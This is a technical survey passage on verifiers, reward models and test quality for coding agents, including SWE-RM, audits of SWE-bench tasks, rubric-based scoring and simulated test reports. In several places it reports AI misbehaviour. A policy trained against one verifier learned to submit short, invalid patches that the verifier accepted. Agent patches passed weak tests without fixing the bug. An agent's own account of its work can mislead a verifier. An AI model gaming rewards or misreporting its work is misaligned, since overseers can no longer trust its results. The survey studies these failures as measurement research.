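At the shortest context length, the verifier could score almost none of the trajectories and did no better than a random choice. The verifiers of SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym could read up to 32,000 tokens, so they might have had trouble with the longer trajectories of 2025 even if their scoring had been perfectly accurate.

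### How much data, and how many successes

More training data improved both selection and calibration, but at different rates. When a verifier was trained on fewer than about 5,000 trajectories, its choices could get worse as the number of attempts rose. Shum and colleagues attribute this decline to occasional failed attempts that receive high scores, much as Cobbe and colleagues did for mathematics. With more than 20,000 trajectories, the verifier's choices improved steadily, and going beyond 25,000 helped little.

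Calibration kept improving after selection levelled off. The expected calibration error was 0.481 with 500 examples, about seven times as high as with 100,000.

The researchers also varied the ratio of successes to failures while keeping the amount of data constant. In the table, "chosen" is the success rate when the verifier chooses among 32 attempts.

| Successes to failures | AUC: Flash | AUC: Max | Calibration error: Flash | Calibration error: Max | Chosen: Flash | Chosen: Max |
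|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.755 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.734 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.736 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.742 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

Shum and colleagues chose two successes per failure, the highest ratio for which they had enough successes. This ratio gave the best AUC and calibration for both policies. The ratio hardly affected selection, where results varied by nine tasks out of 500 for Flash and twelve for Max. The best selection for Max came from the mixture with one success per four failures.

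Part of the effect on calibration comes from a mismatch in success rates. A verifier trained on one success per eight failures learns that about 11% of attempts succeed, but Qwen3-Coder-Max succeeds on 67%. If the verifier gave every attempt a score of 0.11, its calibration error would be 0.56, close to the measured 0.541. Even if every score is too low, the scores can still rank attempts correctly, so selection doesn't suffer. The 2:1 ratio may have done well because it resembles the success rates of the policies in the test. A developer with a much weaker policy might need a different ratio.

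Mixing sources of training data made less difference. When trained on SWE-rebench alone, the verifier chose a successful attempt on 61.2% of tasks for Flash and 71.8% for Max. Adding SWE-smith and SWE-Gym left both figures unchanged and slightly improved calibration. Training on attempts by both Claude and the policy under test raised the AUC by about 0.02 over training on either alone.

### Equal in selection, unequal in training

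The main finding of Shum and colleagues is that two verifiers can be about equally good at choosing among attempts but give very different results as rewards in reinforcement learning. They compared two early verifiers, A and B. Choosing among attempts with A raised the success rate by 4.7 points, and with B by 4.5. When they used each verifier as the reward, the policy improved smoothly with A, but training became unstable and collapsed with B. A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and its calibration error was about a third of B's.

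A small example shows how selection can hide such a difference. Two verifiers, P and Q, each score four attempts at the same task. The weights are the ones GRPO would give the attempts.

| Attempt | Outcome | P's score | Weight | Q's score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 0.9 | +1.13 | 0.9 | +0.97 |
| 2 | Success | 0.8 | +0.85 | 0.1 | −1.62 |
| 3 | Failure | 0.2 | −0.85 | 0.8 | +0.65 |
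| 4 | Failure | 0.1 | −1.13 | 0.6 | 0 |

Both verifiers give attempt 1 the highest score, which is the only score selection uses, so both get full marks for selection. But P ranks the success above the failure in all four success-failure pairs, while Q does so in only two, which gives AUCs of 1 and 0.5. If each attempt has its own bin, the calibration errors are 0.15 and 0.60. Reinforcement learning uses every score, so Q's strongest effect in training is to make a correct attempt less likely, and it also makes a failed one more likely.

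Whether calibration itself matters for training is less clear. Halving all of P's scores would more than double its calibration error, to 0.33, but would not change the weights, because the algorithm subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. Shum and colleagues trained with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which computes its weights the same way. A calibration error can do harm there only if it affects some attempts at a task more than others, as Q's does.

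They also offer a mathematical argument for calibration. Let τ be an attempt, r(τ) its score, c(τ) its true outcome (1 or 0), and ∇log π(τ) the change in the policy's parameters that would make the attempt more likely. They state that if the verifier is calibrated, training on its scores has the same average effect as training on the true outcomes:

E[r(τ) ∇log π(τ)] = E[c(τ) ∇log π(τ)]

This doesn't hold in general. A verifier that gives every attempt the average success rate is perfectly calibrated, but the policy learns nothing from it. The left side is then zero because ∇log π(τ) averages to zero over the policy's own attempts, while the right side is zero only if the policy has nothing left to learn from the true outcomes. Calibration is therefore useful only if the verifier can also tell attempts apart.

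The experiment also cannot separate the two properties, because A was better at both. Both verifiers were trained on 20,000 examples, but A's had two successes per failure and came from several policies and datasets, while B's had one success per four failures and came only from Claude's attempts on SWE-rebench. The experiment does show, by one counterexample, that a verifier that selects well does not necessarily provide a usable reward.

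### Selection results

For each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the finished SWE-RM chose among 32 attempts by each policy. DeepSWE is another pair of verifiers for software agents. Agentless uses generated tests to select patches.

| Method | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless, generated tests | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| SWE-Gym's verifier | 51.2% | 65.4% |
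| DeepSWE, generated tests | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| DeepSWE, learned verifier | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | 62.0% | 74.6% |

SWE-RM raised the weaker policy's score by 10.4 points and the stronger one's by 7.6. SWE-Gym's verifier had raised its own agent's score from 20.6% to 32.0%, but in this comparison using it gave slightly worse results than making one attempt. It had been trained on 2,636 trajectories, which is within the range where Shum and colleagues found that selection can deteriorate. Most of the new trajectories were also probably too long for it.

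On Flash's attempts, the AUC was 0.783 for SWE-RM and 0.776 for SWE-Gym's verifier, although their selection results are nearly 11 points apart. The researchers computed the AUC over all 16,000 attempts together, so at most one in 500 of the compared pairs consists of two attempts at the same task. Iyengar's within-task AUC would be a better guide to selection, and also to training, since GSPO compares only attempts at the same task.

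SWE-RM also helped OpenHands-LM-32B, a policy outside the Qwen3-Coder family, which reached 48.8% with SWE-RM and 44.6% with the best competing verifier. Extra attempts have helped newer agents less. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) tested SWE-RM on Qwen 3.6 27B and Nemotron 3 Ultra. Going from four attempts to eight raised Qwen's success rate from 66.2% to 67.6% and lowered Nemotron's from 62.2% to 61.6%. On about 18% of the tasks, several attempts tied for the highest score, so the verifier could not choose between them.

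### Adding the score to the test reward

Shum and colleagues also trained a policy by reinforcement learning on tasks from SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench, with 16 attempts per task. In their best set-up, the reward added SWE-RM's score s, which lies between 0 and 1, to a reward based on the tests:

- 1 + s if the patch passed the tests
- s if the agent finished but the patch failed the tests
- s − 0.5 if the agent did not finish

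With tests alone, all attempts at a task often get the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from them. The added score ranks the attempts at each task. A policy trained on the combined reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified with a single attempt per task, compared with 51.8% for a policy trained on test results alone. The difference is 15 tasks and comes from single training runs, so its exact size is uncertain. The combined reward also led to better results on four other benchmarks, so the improvement is less likely to be due to chance.

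| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| A poorly calibrated verifier | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

SWE-RM alone was about as good a reward as the tests, although progress was faster at first and weaker later. A developer could therefore train a policy on tasks that have no tests, but some tests are still needed to train the verifier, since SWE-RM learned from about 100,000 test results. The poorly calibrated verifier in the last row was a third one, separate from A and B, trained on 5,000 attempts. It also had a lower AUC, so it is again unclear whether the poor calibration or the lower AUC caused the worse result.

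The combined reward has a weakness when every attempt at a task fails. Suppose four failed attempts score 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.06. The verifier rates all of them as almost certainly wrong, but after division by the tiny standard deviation, the last one gets a weight of +1.7, the same as the tests would give one success alongside three failures. Training then reinforces a failed attempt because of a difference that may be noise. Shum and colleagues removed tasks that were too hard or too easy for the policy, which should make such groups less common.

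The formula also gives the test results priority whenever they conflict with the verifier's score, because a patch that passes the tests earns at least 1 and a patch that fails them earns at most 1. If a faulty patch passes and a correct one fails, the faulty patch gets the higher reward, even if SWE-RM scores the correct one higher.

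## How often a passing test means the task was done

SWE-Gym's verifier and SWE-RM both learned from hidden tests. Several groups have since audited such tests and found that they sometimes fail correct patches and pass wrong ones.

### Three kinds of fault

A patch can pass a project's test without resolving the issue it was written to fix. An issue in seaborn, a plotting library, asked that a curve-fitting function called PolyFit cope with missing data. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch by an IBM agent that dropped the missing values from x and from y separately. The patch passed because the project's test deletes x and y from the same rows, which keeps the two lists the same length. If only an x value is missing, the lists end up with different lengths and the function stops with an error.

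Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI gives an example from pylint, a program that analyses Python code. The issue was a request for pylint's diagrams to show the types that programmers declare. The human fix added a function named `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so many correct patches fail at the import, before the tests check any diagrams.

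Finally, the task description may leave out some of what the tests check. In SymPy, a mathematics library, one pull request fixed three bugs in a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic. The tests cover all three, but the task description includes the report of only one. OpenAI found that models often fix that bug and then fail the tests for the other two. Like an overly strict test, an incomplete description can cause a reasonable attempt to be labeled 0. But someone could repair the SymPy task without changing the tests, by adding the two missing reports to the description.

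People can disagree about whether a test is too strict. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a disputed task from MONAI, a medical imaging library. The issue reports that a function mishandles arrays with no dimensions and illustrates the cause with a plain integer. The hidden test runs the function on both an integer and an array. Two language models audited the task, and one held that testing the integer went beyond the issue, while the other held that a fix that still mishandles integers has not dealt with the cause.

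### Wrong patches that pass

Yu, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified and for SWE-bench Lite, another selection, with 300 tasks. They ran the new tests on the human fixes and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. Whenever a patch behaved differently from the human fix, two of the researchers examined the case by hand. They found 345 wrong patches that the benchmarks had recorded as successes, 176 in Lite and 169 in Verified.

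Weak tests caused only about half of the errors in Verified. The extra tests exposed 92 wrong patches there, and the researchers found 79 when they repaired the program that reads the test log, with two patches in both counts. When a log entry ran over two lines, the old program could read a comment such as "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. The repair changed the list of required tests for 271 of the 500 tasks.

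The 92 patches were among 584 that had passed on 26 tasks with weak tests, so even on these tasks, most of the passing patches also passed the new tests. The count is a minimum because the method works only on tasks that some agent has solved and finds only the mistakes that GPT-4o's tests trigger.

A later method found many more faulty patches that had passed the tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) first added tests for lines of code that the human fix affects but the existing tests never run. They then had a language model write subtly faulty versions of that fix that still passed, and added tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 19.8% (2,184 of 11,041) of the passing patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

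Adding tests can also cause correct patches to fail. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the SWE-ABS developers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests tied to particular behaviour of the human fix. They revised or removed these tests before their main evaluation, but some of the remaining tests are debatable. In the main example from *SWE-ABS*, the web framework Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The human fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches omit the conversion and fail a new test that uses a password of another type, such as a number. Anyone who thinks the issue concerned only ordinary passwords would count these patches as correct. The 19.8% figure therefore depends partly on how much a fix should cover beyond the case in the issue.

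### Right patches that fail

OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. Of the 138 tasks, 35.5% had tests that enforce implementation details, as in the pylint example, and 18.8% had tests for functions missing from the description, as in the SymPy example. Another 5.1% had other faults.

These shares apply to tasks that OpenAI picked because a model struggled with them. The total of 59.4% is 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark is flawed, since the audit left out the other 362 tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier put the share of flawed tasks at 5–10%. Three experts had also reviewed every task before it entered the benchmark, so careful human review misses many of these faults.

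A faulty test also changes what a pass means. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release history. A passing label on such a task is partly evidence that the model remembered the name, and a verifier trained on that label could learn to give higher scores to patches that use it.

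OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose issues come with requirements written by people. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, a researcher made the final decisions, and this review found 200 tasks broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the whole benchmark are broken.

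The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. Engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents named it in 4.1%. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests can explain some of these passes, and memory or lucky guesses may explain others.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) regraded patches that had failed on SWE-bench Verified, whereas both audits judged tasks. A language model loosened the suspect requirements in the tests, and the researchers reran them on failed patches from the 30 leading submissions. Roughly two-thirds of the regraded patches then passed. The same procedure let through 32% of failed patches on tasks without a suspected fault, so some of the two-thirds may be wrong patches that passed only because the tests were easier.

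### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

Tests cover only part of what a software project needs from a change. In March 2026, METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, published a comparison of test results with the judgments of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, without being told who or what had written each change.

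The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. The projects had already merged all of these changes, so a maintainer's decision is itself a noisy label. METR allows for this by dividing each acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the models' test pass rate. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

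These figures give a rough estimate of how often maintainers would merge a change that passes the tests. Five models each attempted 95 tasks, and 265 of the 475 attempts (56%) passed. The merge rate is 34.9 points lower, so maintainers would merge about 21% of all attempts, or fewer than four in ten of those that passed. The latter share is a little over half the rate for human changes.

Many of the rejected changes may still have fixed the bug. The maintainers could reject a change for failing to solve the problem, breaking other code, or having poor code quality. A rejection for poor quality shows that the test gave the wrong label if success means a change that the project can use, but not if it only means that the bug is gone. A developer who trains a verifier has to choose between these meanings. The OpenHands critic learned from merges and from how much of the code survived.

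Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and better instructions might remove many of the problems, so METR doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable changes. It also doesn't claim that benchmarks are useless for comparing models. The reviews were somewhat artificial, because the maintainers could not run the project's automated checks and were told to ignore missing tests. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR treats this as weak evidence. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, among models that led the field at their release.

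The study assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. To check this, METR showed maintainers 31 such changes for 27 tasks, and they found that the tests had wrongly rejected a change on only one task. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI deliberately chose hard tasks and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. METR's check would also miss a working patch that failed the tests if the maintainer turned it down too.

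### The audit of SWE-Gym

Faulty tasks distort scores when used in benchmarks and affect what agents and verifiers learn when used in training. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues published an audit of SWE-Gym, which supplied tasks for both SWE-Gym's verifier and SWE-RM. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, examined the tests that fail before a fix and must pass after it, one check at a time. If either model suspected that a check would reject correct fixes, each wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed from the human fix in the suspect detail. They then ran the tests on these alternatives.

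The audit counted a task as faulty if its tests rejected an alternative fix that the language model proposing it considered a reasonable reading of the issue. By this measure, 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) were faulty. Running the tests proves that they reject the alternative, but only a language model had judged the alternative reasonable, so two of the researchers labelled a random sample without seeing the audit's verdicts.

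| Sample | Size | Result of the human check |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that the audit flagged as too strict | 45 | Both people agreed on 33 |
| Checks from tasks that the audit kept | 30 | One person found 3 too strict, the other 1 |
| Passing patches that the audit judged wrong | 15 | One person found 10 wrong, the other 12 |

The two people upheld about three-quarters of the flagged checks, so the true share of faulty tasks is probably below 55%. For tasks that a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model solved in some of its eight attempts, they upheld 25 of 37.

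The faults were concentrated in tasks that looked hard. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those the Qwen model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes and couldn't be remedied by adding to the task description, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Adding to the description did help with one task from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services. The test required an exact error message that the issue didn't give. After the researchers added one sentence with the message, the model went from zero successes in eight attempts to seven.

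Wrong patches that passed the tests were just as common on easy tasks as on hard ones. Of 1,854 distinct passing patches on audited tasks, 26% were wrong by a strict standard, which required both language models to judge the patch incorrect and a script to show that it changed some behaviour that the human fix left unchanged. The evidence was inconclusive for another 37%.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the Qwen model by reinforcement learning on different sets of 512 tasks. The original and audited sets had the same mix of difficulty. The table shows success rates on tasks from projects outside the training data, averaged over three training runs.

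| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with extra tests against wrong patches | 62.6% | 57.3% |

The audited tasks gave gains of 2.4 and 2.7 points over the original tasks on the two benchmarks. Results from individual runs overlap on each benchmark, but every run on audited tasks had a larger average gain across the two than any run on original tasks.

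Replacing the never-solved tasks, a common and easy precaution, didn't have the same effect. GRPO learns only from groups of attempts whose rewards differ, so never-solved tasks with faulty tests do little harm. They supplied 0.9% of these groups, while faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved supplied 19.5%. One of the sometimes-solved tasks, from the data library pandas, was to add a warning about an outdated feature. The task description didn't give the wording, but the test required one particular sentence. In one group of eight attempts, all added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and earned the reward, while four others failed only because of their wording. Training on this group therefore taught the policy to reproduce that sentence.

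SWE-RM had used a similar filter, dropping every task on which no attempt succeeded. The filter should help more in training a verifier, because a verifier learns from each failed attempt separately and would also learn from any wrong labels on never-solved tasks. But it keeps faulty tasks that agents sometimes solve.

The extra tests caught about a quarter of the wrong patches in a sample but made no detectable difference to the results. Wrong patches could still be harmful without affecting the results, because the benchmarks' own tests may accept them too.

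### A judge for task quality

Auditing tasks by writing and running alternative fixes is expensive, and cost Zhang and colleagues at least $1.30 per task. The Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026) describes a simpler check on tasks. The paper treats every verifier as a proxy for what the user wants, and assesses whether it is cheap enough to use at scale, faithful to the user's intention and hard to exploit. By these standards, unit tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit, but they capture only a small part of the intention.

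The Qwen team's judge is a language model that can explore the repository and run commands. It reads the task description and the tests, and in some versions the human fix, and answers two questions:

1. Is the description clear enough for an engineer to make a meaningful attempt?
2. Do the tests match the description, or are they stricter or more lenient?

The team labelled a set of tasks by hand to test the judge. One task's description was only "do-while loop", although its tests also covered bitwise operations. Another description referred the reader to a private Slack channel. In a third task, the tests required a message with a typo. The table shows precision and recall for three versions of the judge, each taking a majority vote of three answers from the same model.

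| What the judge sees besides the task | Clear description: precision | Recall | Matching tests: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.5% | 92.2% | 73.5% | 76.6% |
| Worked examples | 100% | 85.7% | 78.7% | 78.7% |
| Worked examples and the human fix | 100% | 83.1% | 75.9% | 87.2% |

The names of the two labels suggest that a positive verdict means the description is clear for one label and the tests match the task for the other. On that reading, every description the third version accepted was clear, but about a quarter of the tasks whose tests it accepted had a mismatch. The percentages are consistent with it accepting 41 of 47 well-matched tasks and 13 mismatched ones. With so few tasks, a difference of two points is a single task. Deciding whether the tests match is harder because the judge has to work out from the code what they check.

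Even this imperfect filter seems to help. When the Qwen team trained a model by reinforcement learning with and without it, filtering improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, while results on SWE-bench Verified stayed about the same. As in the SWE-Gym audit, the team found that tasks that were never solved were faulty much more often than tasks a model usually solved.

### How label errors get into training data

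As with any verifier, the precision of a set of tests depends on how often the agent succeeds. Let p be the share of attempts that truly succeed, s the chance that a successful attempt passes the tests, and f the chance that a failed attempt passes. The share of passing attempts that truly succeeded is

P(success | pass) = p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose the tests pass 95% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones. If an agent makes 1,000 attempts and 20% are correct, 190 of the 200 correct attempts pass, and so do 80 of the 800 wrong ones. So 190 of the 270 passing attempts, or 70%, are correct. If 60% of the agent's attempts are correct, 570 correct attempts and 40 wrong ones pass, so 93% of the passing attempts are correct.

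| True success rate | Measured pass rate | Passing attempts that are wrong | Failing attempts that are correct | All labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 67% | 0.3% | 9.8% |
| 20% | 27% | 30% | 1.4% | 9.0% |
| 60% | 61% | 7% | 7.7% | 7.0% |
| 80% | 78% | 3% | 18% | 6.0% |

As the agent improves, the overall share of wrong labels changes little, but fewer of the errors fall on passing attempts and more on failing ones. Where they fall matters because developers rarely train on passing and failing attempts in the proportions the agent produces. SWE-Gym trained its verifier on equal numbers of each. For an agent that solves 20% of its tasks, that balance would raise the share of wrong labels from 9% to about 15%, because it gives more weight to passing attempts, which are mislabeled more often. With two passing attempts per failing one, the ratio Shum and colleagues chose,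 the share would be 20%. If a developer fine-tuned the agent only on passing attempts, 30% of the examples would be wrong.

The calculation assumes that f stays at 10% as agents improve, but the results of *SWE-ABS* suggest that it is higher for strong agents. Its 30 agents made 15,000 attempts, of which 11,041 passed the original tests. If the strengthened tests are right and the original tests rejected no correct patch, 8,857 attempts (59%) succeeded. At that success rate, the formula predicts that 93% of passes are successes, but the measured share was 80%. Of the 6,143 failed attempts, 2,184 had passed the original tests, so f was about 36%. The likely reason is that strong agents' mistakes are often subtle, which makes them easier for tests to miss.

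The formula also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. The same tests grade every attempt at a task, so the same mistake gets the same wrong label each time, as with the 25 Django patches, and these errors don't average out.

Faulty labels also distort the measurement of verifiers. If a verifier correctly judges 1,000 attempts by the agent that solves 20% of its tasks, it accepts the 200 successes and rejects the 800 failures. But only 190 of the successes passed the tests, and so did 80 of the failures. Measured against the test results, the verifier therefore has 95% precision and only 70% recall. A verifier that reproduced every mistake in the tests would score 100% on both.

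## Software verifiers that use rubrics, predicted test reports or generated tests

Developers who want to verify a patch often can't run a suitable test. To run a repository's tests, they need a container, a packaged installation of the software the repository depends on. Many repositories fail to build in one, and *SWE-World* notes that dataset developers discard a vast number of pull requests for this reason. Other repositories build but have no test for the bug. When an agent repairs a newly reported bug, usually nobody has written a test for it yet.

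Researchers tried several ways to avoid these problems in 2026. They evaluated all the resulting verifiers on SWE-bench Verified, so its faulty tests affect every success rate below, even for verifiers that were not trained on test results.

### Criteria from an agent that has read the code

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, 2026) scores patches without running them, using a rubric that a language model writes for each issue. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, has up to 30 turns as an agent to search the repository and read its files, including the existing tests. It can't see the hidden tests, the human fix or the project's history.

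The agent writes about 20 criteria in four groups. They cover which files the patch should change, whether it does what the issue asks, whether it leaves tests and unrelated code alone, and how the program should behave when it runs. (The OpenHands critic also uses rubrics, but those describe an agent's behaviour in sessions with users.) Each criterion i has a weight wᵢ from 1 ("nice to have") to 3 ("must have"). GPT-5 then reads the issue, the rubric and a patch, and gives each criterion a mark sᵢ of 1 or 0. The patch's score is

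S = Σ wᵢsᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

If the weights add up to 44 and the patch fails criteria worth 14, it scores 30 ÷ 44 = 0.68. GPT-5 doesn't receive the trajectory, because Jain and colleagues had found signs that an agent's account of its work can mislead a verifier.

One of the published rubrics is for an issue in matplotlib, a plotting library. Users who placed a small chart inside a larger one and saved the figure with the "tight" option, which crops the margins, got a crash. The rubric has 22 criteria, including these:

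| Group | Criterion, in shortened form |
|---|---|
| Files changed | Sets the `figure` attribute before measuring the small chart |
| Files changed | Keeps the fix inside the one method concerned |
| Integrity | Doesn't weaken or skip the existing tests for such charts |
| Behaviour | Keeps the small chart at the right position and size |
| Issue | Works for absolute sizes and for percentages |
| Issue | Works when the user saves with the "tight" option |

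Qwen3-32B wrote a patch that stopped the crash by reporting the small chart's size as zero. The patch passed the hidden tests but got a low rubric score. Raghavendra and colleagues explain that it makes the layout ignore the small chart, which is therefore no longer placed correctly in the saved figure. The rubric caught this fault, which the tests missed. But the rubric's first criterion requires the patch to set a particular attribute, so a working patch that fixed the bug another way would lose points.

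### How well rubrics select patches

Raghavendra and colleagues sampled 16 patches per task from each of two policies. They compared rubrics with other ways of choosing a patch, using success rates on SWE-bench Verified.

| How the system chose among 16 patches | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| The patch most similar to the others | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote | 33.6% | 49.0% |
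| Similarity to a patch that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5's direct estimate that the patch is correct | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubrics, written without access to the repository | 36.6% | 52.8% |
| Rubrics, written after exploring the repository | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect verifier | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The full method beat the best alternative without a rubric by 3.5 points for one policy and 4.0 for the other, or about 18 and 20 tasks. The comparison did not include SWE-RM, which had appeared a few weeks earlier. Exploring the repository mattered more for Qwen3-32B, where rubrics without exploration did slightly worse than asking GPT-5 whether the patch was correct. For Qwen3-Coder, exploration added only seven tasks, which could be due to chance.

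Exploration makes the criteria more specific. For a bug in how a parser handled comparison signs, the criterion from the model without access required a change to the relevant code paths, while the agent's criterion required a method called `visit_Compare` in a particular class. A judge can check the specific criterion more easily, but it can fail a correct patch that is organised differently, as can the pylint test that required a function named `get_annotation`.

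Two other measurements suggest that the rubrics are often too strict. The human fixes, which all pass the hidden tests, scored only 0.82 on average, and they lost points most often on the criteria about where to make changes. The researchers also looked at patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7, and had GPT-5 classify the failed criteria on a sample of 100 tasks, using the human fix and the tests as a guide. GPT-5 classified 54% of the failures as useful, mostly because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual case, and 46% as not useful, for example because the criterion required one particular solution. GPT-5 had also done the original scoring, so this isn't an independent check.

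Writing a rubric and using it to score 16 patches cost $0.29 per task, compared with $0.52 for writing and running tests. In principle, the agent could also read code that doesn't build, but the experiment didn't test this because the agent explored repositories inside the working containers of SWE-bench Verified.

Writing and marking a rubric uses no test results, so the method avoids learning the tests' errors. It has its own errors, such as the overly specific criteria. The evaluation still depends on the tests, which would have counted the faulty matplotlib patch as a success. The AUC of 0.886 that Raghavendra and colleagues report for Qwen3-32B's patches also measures agreement with the tests.

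The researchers also trained a smaller model to write rubrics, using 2,000 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's rubric-writing trajectories. It selected patches better than the same model trained as an ordinary verifier on 4,696 patches with test labels. This is weak evidence that rubrics are better than test labels, because GPT-5 marked the patches against the trained model's rubrics, while the ordinary verifier judged them alone. The ordinary verifier's training set was also in the size range where Shum and colleagues found that selection can get worse with more attempts.

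### Predicting the test report

*SWE-World* keeps the tests but replaces the container with two trained models. While an agent is working, one model predicts the output of each program the agent tries to run. After the agent finishes, the other model, the verifier, predicts the test results. An ordinary program handles searches and edits, which don't need the repository's dependencies.

SWE-RM answers YES or NO straight away. *SWE-World*'s verifier first reasons about the code, then writes a report predicting which tests pass and fail, and gives a label of 1 if every required test passes and 0 otherwise. For the calendar library that crashed on 29 February, the report would cover the new test for that date and the existing test for 28 February. A reader can check the report against the code, which isn't possible with only a score.

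To train the verifier, the researchers ran agents in real containers on tasks from SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-rebench. They collected 21,000 test results, half of them successes. For each one, they gave a larger model the true result and had it write reasoning that led to that result without revealing that it knew the answer. With 4,000 training examples, including this reasoning raised the verifier's accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%. When the researchers used a verifier without reasoning as the reward in reinforcement learning, the policy learned to submit short, invalid patches that the verifier accepted.

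The finished 32-billion-parameter verifier agreed with the real tests on 75.4% of attempts at SWE-bench Verified. It accepted 77.0% of the attempts that passed. Its precision was 77.9%, so it must also have accepted about 27% of the attempts that failed. GLM-4.7, a general-purpose model prompted to do the same job, was slightly more accurate, at 76.8%.

The system made eight attempts at each task, had the verifier score each attempt three times and chose the one with the highest average score. This raised the success rate from 55.0% to 68.2%. On the same attempts, R2E-Gym's learned verifier reached 59.4% and another earlier verifier, built for OpenHands, reached 59.6%.

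This comparison is probably unfair to the earlier verifiers. *SWE-World*'s verifier receives the code of the hidden tests, the human fix, and an analysis of the bug by another model that was given both. The paper defines the input for selection in the same way and doesn't mention removing any of this. R2E-Gym's verifier gets only the issue, the trajectory and the patch. A developer who already has the human fix doesn't need to choose among an agent's attempts, so the 68.2% doesn't indicate how well the method would work on an unsolved issue. Even with the tests and the fix, the verifier was wrong about a quarter of the attempts.

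The method is more useful for training, where developers do have past fixes and tests. A model fine-tuned on 5,700 trajectories from the simulated environment solved 52.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.4% for one fine-tuned on the same number from real containers. The researchers also didn't have to build anything, so they could collect 16,550 tasks from 3,763 repositories, while SWE-Gym covers only 11 repositories. But the simulation does not fully replace running code. When the agent MiniMax-M2.1 received predicted outputs instead of real ones, its success rate fell from 68.4% to 60.2%.

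This verifier depends on test results more than the others in this section, because it is trained to reproduce them. It makes labels easier to obtain but no more accurate. Even a perfect version would reject every correct patch that lacks `get_annotation`, as pylint's tests do.

### Writing tests that catch wrong repairs

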